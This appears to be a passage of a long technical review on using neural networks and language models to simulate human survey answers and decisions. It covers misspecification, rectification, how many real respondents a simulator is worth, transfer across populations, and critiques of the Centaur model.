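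Checking whether the estimates reproduce the data would not have revealed the problem. The standard network's predictions were on average 0.22 from the observed summaries, closer than those of either version of the researchers' method (0.60 and 0.78). Yet its ranges contained the true values only about 3% of the time, averaged over all confidence levels.

The same thing can happen with the choice curve. If someone accepts 38% of gambles worth −$20, a simulator in which people differ only in temperature can match that rate exactly with a temperature of $40. But the person may have a temperature of $20 and overvalue gambles by $10. A 38% rate is ordinary in the simulations, so comparing the person's rate with them would not reveal the error.

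### Making the simulator noisier on purpose

If a network fails because its simulated people never lose concentration, one remedy is to add lapses to the simulation. Wu and colleagues gave each simulated response a 10% chance of being replaced by a coin toss, with a response time drawn from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values unusually often. The network still had to estimate the same parameters, so it learned to give little weight to odd responses.

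This network's average estimates stayed reasonable until about 25% of the responses in one condition were extreme, whereas a single extreme response had been enough to distort the original network's estimates. In the brightness experiment, it gave consistent results whether or not outliers were removed first, and it recovered the expected effect of the instruction to hurry.

The kind of noise mattered. When Wu and colleagues instead drew the odd response times evenly from between 0 and 20 seconds, the network coped even better with slow responses but broke down earlier with fast ones, which are rare in that distribution. O'Callaghan and colleagues tested methods on the spectra of real stars from an unusual group that was rare in the training simulations. A method that added a fixed kind of noise to the simulations was even more overconfident than the standard network.

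Cauchy training also makes estimates worse when the simulator was right to begin with. On 10,000 data sets without odd responses, Wu and colleagues estimated that it reduced accuracy by 12 to 24%, depending on the parameter. The posteriors were also wider, with a loss of efficiency (measured by their variance) of up to 43%. Using fewer odd responses in training reduces the loss of efficiency, but the network then breaks down at a lower level of contamination.

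O'Callaghan and colleagues learn an error model from real data whose parameters are unknown, so they don't have to choose the amount of noise in advance. The error model describes how real observations scatter around simulated ones. They first train a network to imitate the simulator, then fit the error model and the posterior together on the real observations. Finally, they fix the error model and train the posterior further on simulations with the learned errors added. They used 100,000 simulations and 10,000 real observations for each task.

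In the epidemic test, the learned errors were largest for the summaries that the reporting delay affected most, so the network relied more on the other summaries. Averaged over all confidence levels, its ranges contained the true rates about 55% of the time, close to the ideal 50% and far above the standard network's 5%. Without a reporting delay, the method's typical error was 17% larger than the standard network's, and its ranges were somewhat too wide.

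This error model averages zero, so it treats the gap between simulation and reality as extra noise. That worked for the reporting delay, a systematic error, because other summaries still carried reliable information about the infection and recovery rates. It failed for the pendulum with friction, where the error changed what the summaries implied about the amplitude. A different error model might have included friction, but the unlabelled data would not have shown that it was needed. O'Callaghan and colleagues conclude that such cases need stronger information, such as real examples with known parameters.

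Another approach makes the network's answers on real data obey Bayes' rule more closely. Kucharský, Mishra and Habermann (2025), in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, found that this helps even under severe misspecification, if researchers can calculate the probability of the data under the model. The approach brings the network closer to the answer the assumed model implies, which may still be wrong about the person. A method of this kind remained strongly overconfident in O'Callaghan and colleagues' tests, where a network had to approximate those probabilities.

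### Newer networks for many cognitive models

In 2026 researchers began training single networks to handle many cognitive models at once. The first version, *CogFormer* (Huang, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026), estimated parameters accurately, but it was tested on simulations from the model families it had trained on. Its successor, CogFormerV2, covers more than 14.6 billion variants of three kinds of decision model. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (Huang, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that CogFormerV2 also estimates what share of a person's responses are odd, an extension that Wu and colleagues had suggested.

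CogFormerV2 recovered that share consistently in simulations, but the odd responses in them were the same kind as those used in its training. They made up 2% of responses on average and exceeded 10% in only about one data set in 200. Their response times were spread evenly between 0 and 20 seconds, so only about 1% of them were faster than 0.2 seconds. Given Wu and colleagues' results with the same distribution, CogFormerV2 may work less well for people who often guess quickly.

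Huang and colleagues also tested it on simulations from a fourth kind of decision model. It recovered some of the parameters, but its uncertainty estimates were unreliable. Further training on 12.8 million simulations from all four kinds of model improved those estimates and reduced the error on one benchmark from 0.228 to 0.171. To do this, they had to know which model had produced the data, and nobody knows that for real people.

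CogFormerV2's estimates broadly reproduced people's choices and response times in real data from three experiments. The largest discrepancy was in a task where 72 people judged whether statements were true, and predicted response times were off by an average of 110 milliseconds. Huang and colleagues suggest that the discrepancies may come from the cognitive models rather than the network, and they recommend separate tests for misspecification, including the one by Schmitt and colleagues.

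## How much real human data corrects a wrong simulator?

Tests for misspecification can show that a simulator is wrong, but correcting it requires answers from real people. The number of people needed is easy to calculate for a single question.

In the earlier gamble example, the simulator predicts that 56% of people will accept, but only 44% do. Before rounding, its error b is 0.124, so its squared error b² is 0.0155.

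The alternative is to offer the gamble to n randomly chosen people and use the share who accept. That share is right on average but varies by chance. Its expected squared error is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one person's answer. For a yes-or-no question σ² is p(1 − p), which is 0.246 when p is 44%. The two errors are equal when

n = σ²/b² = 0.246/0.0155 ≈ 16

So 16 people predict the answer as well as this simulator. The number rises quickly as simulators improve, because b is squared. A simulator that missed by 3 points would be as good as about 270 people, and one that missed by 1 point, about 2,500.

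### Combining people with a simulator

A researcher can also take a weighted average, giving the simulator a weight of w and the people a weight of 1 − w. The expected squared error is then

w²b² + (1 − w)²σ²/n

It is smallest when w = (σ²/n) / (b² + σ²/n), and at that weight it equals

σ² / (n + σ²/b²)

This is the error of a sample with σ²/b² more people. The simulator in the example therefore adds the equivalent of 16 people to a sample of any size. At the crossover, both sources get the same weight and the squared error is half that of either one alone. The typical misses below are in percentage points.

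| People asked | Best weight on the simulator | Typical miss, people alone | Typical miss, best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 24.8 | 11.1 |
| 16 | 50% | 12.4 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 14% | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, derive the same kind of result for averages with normally distributed noise. They warn against simply pooling real and simulated answers. If 10,000 simulated answers and 100 real ones all count equally, the real answers get about 1% of the weight, and the typical miss in the example would rise from 5.0 points to 12.3.

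The best weight depends on b, and anyone who knew b for this question would already know the answer. Having many questions helps. Jain and colleagues point to Stein's paradox, the statistical result that pulling three or more estimated averages towards an arbitrary point, by an amount calculated from the data, reduces their total expected error. In practice, a researcher can try several weights and keep the one that best predicts human answers held back from training.

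### From one question to many

A network that learns from many questions may need far fewer than 16 people for each. Suppose a simulator's predictions are 12 points too high on every one of 100 gambles, and one person answers each gamble. A single answer is almost no evidence about that gamble, but the average gap between the 100 answers and the 100 predictions is accurate to about 5 points. Subtracting that gap from every prediction reduces the typical error from 12 points to about 5. Averaging the answers to each gamble separately would require about 100 people per gamble, or 10,000 in all, to be as accurate.

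Fine-tuning can similarly exploit shared errors, because one change to a network's weights affects its predictions for many questions. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes Distribution Shift Alignment, a method that fine-tunes a language model on how answers shift between subgroups and cuts the real data needed by 53 to 69%.

If the simulator is instead 12 points too high on half of the gambles and 12 points too low on the other half, the average gap is close to zero and subtracting it doesn't help. If nothing in the descriptions distinguishes the two halves, people have to be asked about every gamble. Otherwise, the network has to learn what distinguishes them, which takes answers to many different questions. About 16 people answered each problem in choices13k, but a network without pretraining still needed thousands of problems to match a pretrained one.

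Jain and colleagues propose a scaling law for training on both kinds of data. For a model trained on n real examples and m surrogate ones (cheap data from another source), with a weight of w on the surrogate data, the error above the lowest achievable level is approximately

w²F + [w²S(m)^(1/β) + (1 − w)²R(n)^(1/β)]^β

F is the error that remains after training on unlimited surrogate data. S(m) is the additional error from having only m surrogate examples, R(n) is the error from training on the n real examples alone, and β describes how quickly errors fall with more data. When β is 1 and surrogate data are unlimited, the formula is the same as the one for the gamble, with F in place of b².

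Reducing w lowers the floor that F sets but makes the model more sensitive to noise in the real data. With a fixed number of people, even unlimited simulated answers therefore have a limited benefit. In the gamble example with 100 people, they can reduce the typical miss from 5.0 points to 4.6 at best.

The researchers tested the law on several tasks, including judging whether film reviews from IMDB were positive. The surrogate data for that task were film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes or book reviews from Goodreads. The law predicted the error well for most mixtures. Training on both sources with a well-chosen weight beat training on either one, but without weighting, adding surrogate data sometimes made the results worse. None of the surrogate data came from simulated people, so these tests support the law for mixing data but don't show how large F is for a language model simulating a person.

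### Rectification

Another approach leaves the simulator as it is and corrects the final estimate. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, and survey researchers often call it rectification. It needs a large group of N people with known characteristics, such as age and income, and a small random sample of n people from the same population who have answered the question.

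1. The simulator produces an answer for each of the N people, and the researcher averages these answers.
2. It also produces an answer for each of the n people in the sample, and the researcher subtracts it from that person's real answer.
3. The researcher adds the average of these gaps to the average from step 1.

If f(x) is the simulated answer for a person with characteristics x, and y is a real answer, the estimate is

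(1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

where the first sum runs over the large group and the second over the sample. Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, give a one-line proof that it is unbiased. Its expected value is E[f] + E[y] − E[f], which is E[y] whatever the simulator predicts. The variance is

Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

Simulated answers are easy to generate, so N can be made large enough that the first term almost vanishes. The second term depends on how much the simulator's errors vary from person to person, not on their average. If every simulated answer is too low by the same amount, the correction removes the error completely.

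An unbiased method gives the right answer on average over many possible samples. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026, *This human study did not involve human subjects*) caution that no method can guarantee an unbiased estimate from one finite sample, and that researchers often overlook this. Even the average is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased if the simulator was trained on the same human answers used to measure its error, because its errors then look smaller than they are.

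Rectification doesn't reduce the number of people needed when Var(y − f) is as large as Var(y), the variance of the human answers. This is the case in the gamble example, where the simulator predicts 56% for everyone. Subtracting the same number from every answer doesn't change the variance, and the corrected estimate is the average of the n people. To be useful in rectification, a simulator has to predict which people will accept the gamble. The weighted average gained the equivalent of 16 people from this simulator, but only by accepting some bias in return for less noise.

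Suppose half of the population is cautious and accepts the gamble 24% of the time, while the other half is bold and accepts it 64% of the time. The simulator can tell the groups apart but predicts 36% and 76%, 12 points too high for both. With unlimited simulated answers, rectification makes answers from 100 real people as informative as answers from 119, and the gain would be the same without the 12-point error.

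If the simulator instead answers "yes" or "no" for each person, as a language model playing a survey respondent usually does, each simulated answer contains its own random noise. Subtracting that answer from a real one adds the noise to the estimate, so the same 100 people give an estimate only as precise as 60 people would give without the simulator.

Later versions of the method avoid this loss by multiplying every simulated answer by a number λ between 0 and 1. At 0 the researcher ignores the simulator, and at 1 its answers count in full. A version called PPI++ chooses the λ that minimises the estimated variance. In the example with yes-or-no answers, the best λ is 0.16, and 100 people then give as precise an estimate as 103 would without the simulator. In general, with unlimited simulated answers, n people give the precision of n/(1 − ρ²) people, where ρ is the correlation between the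 real and simulated answers of the same people. The correlation must be about 0.71 to double the effective size of a human sample.

*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) defines an index of how hard it is to correct a model's errors on each survey question. The paper shows that researchers should allocate respondents in proportion to the square root of this index, so a question with four times the difficulty gets twice as many people. They should not base the allocation on the model's overall accuracy on each question, because a large but constant error is easy to remove.

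### How many people is a language model worth?

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, estimated this for eight language models, using questions that many people had already answered. For each question, they built a confidence interval from the first k simulated answers. They then looked for the largest k at which the intervals still contained the human average often enough. With more simulated answers, the intervals narrow around the wrong value. In their illustration, where the true share is 40% and the simulated share is 60%, the interval excludes the true share after about 18 simulated answers.

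Their number is the crossover σ²/b², up to a constant factor, calculated with the variance of the simulated answers and for a question on which the model does unusually badly. They compare a language model to a call centre with a fixed staff of real people. Someone who calls it thousands of times learns very precisely what the staff think, but nothing about anyone else.

On 385 questions from US opinion surveys, the best model, GPT-4o, gave answers worth about as much as those of 58 real people. A survey that small typically misses the true split on an evenly divided yes-or-no question by 6 or 7 percentage points. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to imitate pupils' answers, no model's answers were worth much more than those of 20 real pupils. The newest model tested was GPT-5 mini, and more recent ones may do better.

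Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, measured the effect of rectification. They simulated answers to three survey questions about how much people had eaten in the past day, whether they lived better than their parents had at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. They used four language models and four ways of simulating respondents, with 100 real answers to each question for the correction. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true value.

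| Source of simulated answers | No correction | Rectified, λ = 1 | Rectified, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on earlier waves of the survey | 35% | 7% | 2.8% |
| Fine-tuning on other survey data | 86% | 19% | 3.5% |
| Prompts with demographic details | 56% | 11% | 4.3% |
| Prompts with a persona from past answers | 51% | 9% | 5.4% |

Without correction, all four did worse on average than a crude baseline that used people's previous-day answers for the food question and random answers for the other two. The baseline had an error of 24%.

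The last column makes the simulations look more useful than they were. The best λ averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, depending on the question, so most of the accuracy came from the 100 people. Adding the simulated answers increased the effective sample size by 1 to 14% compared with using those people alone. Even a 14% increase implies a correlation of only about 0.35 between real and simulated answers. With λ fixed at 1, precision fell in every case, and in the worst case the estimate from 100 people plus simulations was only as precise as one from 27 people alone.

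Hullman and colleagues report a similar result from a larger study of moral dilemmas. Adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones made the human sample equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions. They attribute such modest gains partly to people often answering the same question differently on different occasions. They also ask whether researchers with enough human data to measure a model's bias would be just as satisfied with the human data alone. The extra complexity of adding simulated data makes more sense when precision matters a great deal and participants are expensive, as in trials of health interventions.

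### Fine-tuning or rectification

The same human answers can't safely be used for both fine-tuning and rectification, so a researcher with a fixed budget has to divide them. Krsteski and colleagues tried five ways of dividing 1,000 answers to the food question. The error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for rectification. Precision was highest with 800 for fine-tuning, but that estimate was very uncertain and the error was larger.

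Ye and colleagues explain how the best division depends on the task. They assume that fine-tuning on s answers leaves errors with a variance of

A·s^(−k) + B

where A and k describe how fast fine-tuning helps and B is the part it can never remove. Rectification with the other n − s answers then gives an estimate whose variance is this quantity divided by n − s. If B is zero, the best share for fine-tuning is k/(k + 1), which is one third when k is 0.5. If B is larger than zero, the best share shrinks towards zero as the budget grows. Human answers are hard to predict from a few personal details, so B is probably large in most surveys, which fits the finding that a fifth was enough.

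They also give a test for whether fine-tuning followed by rectification beats a plain average of all the human answers. The fine-tuned model must explain a larger share of the variance in those answers than the share of answers used to fine-tune it. For example, if fine-tuning uses 20% of the answers, the model must explain more than 20% of the variance.

Ordinary fine-tuning reduces squared error, including constant errors that rectification would remove anyway. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reduce the variance of its errors instead, the variance of the final estimate fell by a further 22 to 42%. On a dataset of wine reviews, their method needed 48 to 54% fewer human ratings to estimate the average rating as accurately as human ratings alone. This reduction was much larger than in the opinion surveys, perhaps because text about a wine predicts its rating better than a person's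 age and income predict their opinions.

Rectification corrects an average but leaves every simulated answer as wrong as before. A developer who wants to train an AI system on simulated behaviour therefore still needs a better simulator, and Krsteski and colleagues recommend spending all the human data on fine-tuning in that case. A correct overall average can also hide errors in subgroups. When Krsteski and colleagues shifted all the simulated answers to the food question by the same amount, the error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%.

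### Simulated participants in research

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a hopeful case for simulated participants in *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. In the largest test they cite, covering 70 experiments on representative US samples, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects after an adjustment for measurement error. In another test, simulations built from long interviews with 1,052 people predicted those people's survey answers 85% as well as their own answers from two weeks earlier did.

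Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that simulated people are often too alike. In one game, players ask for between 11 and 20 points and get a 20-point bonus if they ask for one less than their opponent. Language models nearly always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. Anthis and colleagues consider such problems solvable and recommend using simulations for pilot and exploratory studies in the meantime.

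Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, are more sceptical, but much of their evidence is about older models such as GPT-4. Some of it also measures how well a model performs a task instead of how closely it resembles people. For example, they criticise GPT-4 for earning lower trading returns than people, but a model that earned higher returns than people would simulate human traders just as poorly.

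Hullman and colleagues also accept simulations for exploration. For studies meant to confirm a hypothesis, they want rectification or a similar statistical correction, and they reject the common practice of checking a model against some human results and then trusting it on related questions. Even a highly accurate model can mislead, because small errors can correlate with the variable under study. Suppose a model slightly overestimates donations by supporters of one party and slightly underestimates those by supporters of the other. Its average error may be zero, but its estimate of the difference between the parties will be wrong. In a test they cite, labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate with a bias of about 30% and 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

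*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) shows how much the choice of model can matter. In the experiment, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, some with an AI-generated credibility label and some without. Three language models then rated the same headlines while playing the same people. The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of otherwise unexplained variation that the label accounts for.

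| Respondents | Effect of the label | Gap between headlines favouring one's own side and the other side (points out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.002 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 0.001 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 0.168 | 0.00 |

All three models reproduced the direction of the label's effect. GPT-5.2 also came close to its size, but Llama's estimate was more than fifty times the human effect. Without the human ratings, nobody could have been sure which model's estimate to trust.

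Even exploratory use has risks. Hullman and colleagues describe a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. The simulations also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. If a researcher used simulations with those rates to screen 100 hypotheses, 10 of them true, about 8 true hypotheses and 75 false ones would pass. A hypothesis that passed would be no more likely to be true than one picked at random. This case is pessimistic because both rates are the highest for any model and some of the original null results may have been wrong.

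Simulations may be more useful for ranking several versions of an experiment than for deciding whether an effect exists. In most fields, nobody yet knows how reliable those rankings are. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories could find out by publishing both their human results and how they used simulations to choose their experiments.

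## Do corrected models stay accurate for new people and new situations?

Human data correct a model only for the kinds of people and questions in the data. When researchers fine-tune a network on choices between gambles, they adjust it until it matches those participants' answers to those gambles. In symbols, training looks for the f that minimises

Σ p(x) (f(x) − m(x))²

where x is a situation, p(x) is how often it occurs in the training data, m(x) is the share of participants who choose a given option in it, and f(x) is the model's prediction of that share. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, distinguish two changes that can make the fitted model inaccurate elsewhere. In model shift, new people answer the same questions differently, so m changes. In covariate shift, the questions are different, so p changes. If a question never came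 up in training, p(x) is zero and the data do not constrain f(x) directly. The prediction then depends on the model's structure.

### Students in a laboratory and workers online

In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Tobias Thomas and colleagues report a large difference between two datasets that researchers use to study how people choose between gambles. One, from the 2015 prediction competition, covers students at two Israeli universities, who made 750 choices each and earned 45 shekels on average (more than $10). The other, choices13k, covers online workers who made 200 choices each for $0.75 plus a bonus.

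The researchers pretrained Bourgin and colleagues' network on the cognitive model BEAST, fine-tuned one copy on each dataset, and tested each copy on both datasets. The table gives the MSE on test problems, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Laboratory choices | Online choices |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Network fine-tuned on laboratory choices | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Network fine-tuned on online choices | 1.38 | 1.00 |

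Each round of fine-tuning made the network much better than BEAST at predicting the group it had learned from, but worse than BEAST at predicting the other group. BEAST had an advantage in the laboratory because its parameters came from laboratory choices. Even so, a network trained on human answers to thousands of problems was typically off by 12 percentage points when predicting the students' choices, compared with 10 for BEAST.

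Pretraining on BEAST helped the network trained on online choices predict the laboratory group's choices. Its error on the laboratory problems was 1.38 with pretraining and 1.94 without it.

The two datasets have few problems in common, so Thomas and colleagues compared the two networks' predictions for the same gambles to find out where the groups differed. The networks disagreed most when one gamble was clearly better. In the clearest cases, one gamble stochastically dominates the other, meaning that its chance of paying at least a given amount is never lower and, for some amounts, is higher. For example, a 90% chance of $96 with 5% chances of $14 and $12 dominates an 85% chance of $96 with a 5% chance of $90 and a 10% chance of $12. In 95% of such problems, students chose the dominant gamble 84 to 100% of the time, and online workers chose it 62 to 97% of the time.

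This pattern suggested that the online workers' decisions were noisier. The researchers tested the idea by adding two kinds of noise to the predictions of the laboratory network:

p(online) = 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.72 × L(0.62 × log-odds of p(laboratory))

L is the logistic curve, which turns log-odds back into a probability. The formula models 28% of the workers as guessing (the first term) and the rest as choosing like the students, but at a temperature about 60% higher (the second term). The temperature T is higher because the difference in value is divided by T, so multiplying the log-odds by 0.62 is the same as raising T. If the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose a gamble, the formula reduces this to 76%.

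Fitting only those two numbers to the online data reduced the laboratory network's error on online choices from 2.77 to 1.53, but raised its error on laboratory choices from 0.53 to 1.43. Such noise doesn't change which gamble the network predicts people will favour, so much of the difference between the groups was in how consistently they chose the better gamble.

The 28% doesn't measure how many people were inattentive, because the datasets record only the share of choices that went to each gamble and don't identify who guessed. The online workers also had fewer rounds to learn from the results. The students' choices may not be the right standard either. Thomas and colleagues cite research in which laboratory participants often failed to follow instructions, and a study in which online workers did better than laboratory participants on an attention check. A developer whose users will be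 hurried and have little at stake might do better with the online data.

### Why a wrong theory can transfer better

Andrews and colleagues tested transfer across many more groups. They treat each group of participants as a domain and define a model's transfer error as its average error on a new domain after being fitted only to other domains. They use the MSE and report its square root, which is in dollars. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so they also calculate a normalised transfer error by dividing this error by the lowest error that any of their models achieves when fitted directly to the new group. A value of 2 means that the error is twice that minimum.

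Andrews and colleagues took their 44 domains from 14 papers in experimental economics. Participants had given certainty equivalents for lotteries, the certain amounts they considered as good as the lotteries. The researchers compared expected utility theory with one parameter, prospect theory with up to four, and two flexible algorithms: a random forest and kernel regression (which relies on answers to similar lotteries).

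When the training and test data came from the same group, both algorithms beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, but their lead was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% larger than the forest's, and expected utility's was 21% larger.

The models' ranking changed when each model was tested on a different group from the one it was fitted to. Across all pairs of groups, the 5th percentile of the normalised transfer error was 1.02 for both prospect theory and the forest, so in favourable cases both did nearly as well as possible. In unfavourable cases the forest did worse, with a 95th percentile of 6.42, compared with 2.62 for prospect theory.

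Those percentiles can also be used to forecast the transfer error for a 45th group. If the group comes from the same source as the other 44, its error is like a random draw from the same collection. The chance that it falls between the two percentiles is at least 2 × 0.95 × 43/45 − 1, or about 81%. When Andrews and colleagues trained on three groups at a time, the forest still did worse, but by a smaller margin.

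The forest's large errors came from lotteries unlike the ones it had learned from, not from quirks of one group that other people don't share. Thirty of the groups came from a single study across different countries, and 29 of those had priced the same 27 lotteries. Among these 30 groups, the theories and the algorithms had nearly identical transfer errors. People in different countries gave different answers, but this reduced the accuracy of both kinds of model equally.

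A small example in the paper shows why. People assign a value of $3 to an even chance of $10 or nothing. Both expected utility and a decision tree can fit that answer perfectly. People assign a value of $11 to a second lottery, which pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise. The tree was fitted to only the first answer, so it predicts $3 again, while expected utility predicts just under $11.

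Expected utility is wrong about people in many ways, but it limits how wrong a prediction can be. Whatever its parameter, it puts the value of a lottery between the smallest and largest prize, so its prediction here had to be between $10 and $20. It also assumes that a person has the same attitude to risk for every lottery, so data on one lottery helps predict choices about others. These restrictions make the model slightly less accurate on the training data, because they prevent it from fitting every pattern, but they keep its errors small outside that data if they are roughly true of people.

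Rigidity alone does not make a model accurate in a new domain. Andrews and colleagues point out that a model with the same large error everywhere would lose little by moving to a new domain and still predict badly there. Theory also offers limited protection against the shift between laboratory and online choices, because that shift was largely in how people answered. BEAST's error on the online choices was 2.53, not much lower than the laboratory network's 2.77.

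### Centaur's tests on new experiments

Another way to avoid large errors in new situations is to train on so many experiments that few situations are entirely new. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, did this with Centaur, a fine-tuned version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B. They transcribed 160 psychological experiments into text by hand to make a dataset called Psych-101, which has 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in tasks involving gambling, memory, learning and planning. Centaur was given each participant's whole session but was trained to predict only that person's responses.

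The table shows the probability each model assigned to people's actual responses. The percentages are geometric means, calculated from the published log-likelihoods.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
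| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

In the first test, Centaur beat the specialised cognitive models in all but one experiment. The second used data from an earlier study that took a task about flying spaceships to planets in search of treasure and replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. In the third, people repeatedly chose among three options whose payoffs they had to discover. Psych-101 contained similar tasks with two options and with more than three, so the three-option task fell between familiar cases. Psych-101 contained no logical reasoning problems. Centaur also predicted people's behaviour in six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

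In the task with three options, the cognitive model did little better than guessing, which would give 33%. But its parameters came from one experiment with two options, while Centaur had learned from 160 experiments, so this result may not contradict Andrews and colleagues, whose rigid theories transferred better. Cognitive models were also at a disadvantage throughout because Binz and colleagues used one set of parameters for everyone. Researchers usually fit these models to each participant separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*.

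Broad training still leaves gaps. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 is strongly biased towards people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. The dataset also leaves out experiments that can't be expressed in words.

### Predicting the next choice and simulating a person

The scores in the table come from predicting one response at a time, after Centaur had seen the participant's real earlier choices. A simulator has to continue from its own choices, which is harder. Suppose someone picks the left option 50 times and then the right option 50 times. The rule "people repeat their last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the same rule generates the choices, it never switches sides.

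Binz and colleagues tested how well Centaur simulates people in three experiments. In the horizon task, which measures how much people explore when they have one or six choices left, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored about as much. In the spaceship task, its simulated participants varied in how they learned, much as people do.

Namazova and colleagues looked at the horizon task choice by choice and came to a different conclusion. People pass up the better-looking option more often when they have several choices left, because they can use what they learn. Although Centaur's total score was similar to people's, it did not reproduce this effect, and its share of good choices did not rise over time as people's does.

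In another of their tests, one option paid off 80% of the time for 50 rounds and 20% of the time for the next 50, and the other option did the reverse. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama, but it adapted less well when it played by itself, and in some runs it never switched. The comparison data came from a simple learning model rather than from people, so this result is weaker evidence about human behaviour than the result from the horizon task.

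The third test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. In this test, people have to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people did, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one. A specialised model predicted and simulated people better than Centaur did.

Other critics changed the instructions. *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* describes tests that removed the task instructions, removed everything but the choices, or added misleading instructions. People could not do the tasks properly without the removed information, so a model that still predicted their recorded choices would have to be relying on patterns in the choices themselves, which may not hold when the task changes. The paper concludes that Centaur is fundamentally limited in understanding instructions.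 Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, report that simple changes to an experiment, or absurd instructions, lead to wildly implausible behaviour. Science (2025) describes complaints that Centaur recalled far more digits than a person could and gave superhuman reaction times.

Some researchers still consider Centaur useful for developing theories. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed 50 experiments, and Centaur supplied 25 simulated participants for each. The resulting theories were then tested on 10 human experiments that had not been used to develop them, and the paper reports that theories from simulated data can generalise to people. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) says that data from models like Centaur are often hard to distinguish from human behaviour, but that researchers must keep calibrating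 any simulator against new human data.

### Does Centaur explain anything?

A model could pass all of these tests and still not explain how people think. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanism. For example, if its training data showed people remembering events better the longer ago they happened, Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the real one, although no serious theory of memory allows it. If Centaur's predictions failed, nobody would know whether the cause was the training data, the architecture or some of its 70 billion parameters, so the failure would not refute any idea about the mind.

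In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026), the same group argues that Centaur doesn't perform 160 different tasks, because in every experiment it reads a text and predicts the next word or symbol. This argument depends on defining a "task" to include the procedure used to carry it out. Someone who needs accurate predictions has no reason to adopt that definition, and Orr and colleagues accept that Centaur may keep getting better at prediction.

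In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of the spaceship task without training them on it. Some fitted human choices about as well as Centaur. Very different systems can produce similar behaviour, so a good fit does not show that a model works the way people do.

Binz and colleagues expected resistance, and their conclusion recalls an old worry that specialists would attack any unified model of cognition like "killer bees". They present a unified theory as the next step, which Centaur does not yet provide, and they show how a model that doesn't explain people's choices can help researchers find an explanation. They prompted another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain how people choose between two products with four expert ratings each. It generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive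 ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the best expert.

The researchers turned this into a cognitive model and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but their model did not. In those cases, people followed a better expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies lowered the model's Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, from 181.7 to 71.7. Centaur scored 72.5, so the revised model fits the choices as well as Centaur does, and anyone can read it.

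Explanation also matters for how well a model transfers to new people and situations. A theory that limits how much people can remember could not predict that someone would recall hundreds of digits, just as expected utility theory could not predict that someone would value a lottery below its smallest prize. Centaur's predictions have no such limits except those it has learned from its data.

### Decision models as stand-ins for consumers and workers

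Language models that simulate people often give answers that are too alike. Decision models, a class of AI model that became popular in 2026, instead assign a probability to each of a question's fixed options. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten of them with eight language models, with a focus on the four with the highest scores on a general decision-making benchmark.

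In a US household survey, people said how they would change their spending if their future earnings unexpectedly rose or fell by 10%. All four leading decision models matched the distribution of human answers more closely than any language model did. Most of the language models matched it less closely than giving all seven answers equal probability, with KL divergences of 1.22 to 2.47 compared with 0.66.

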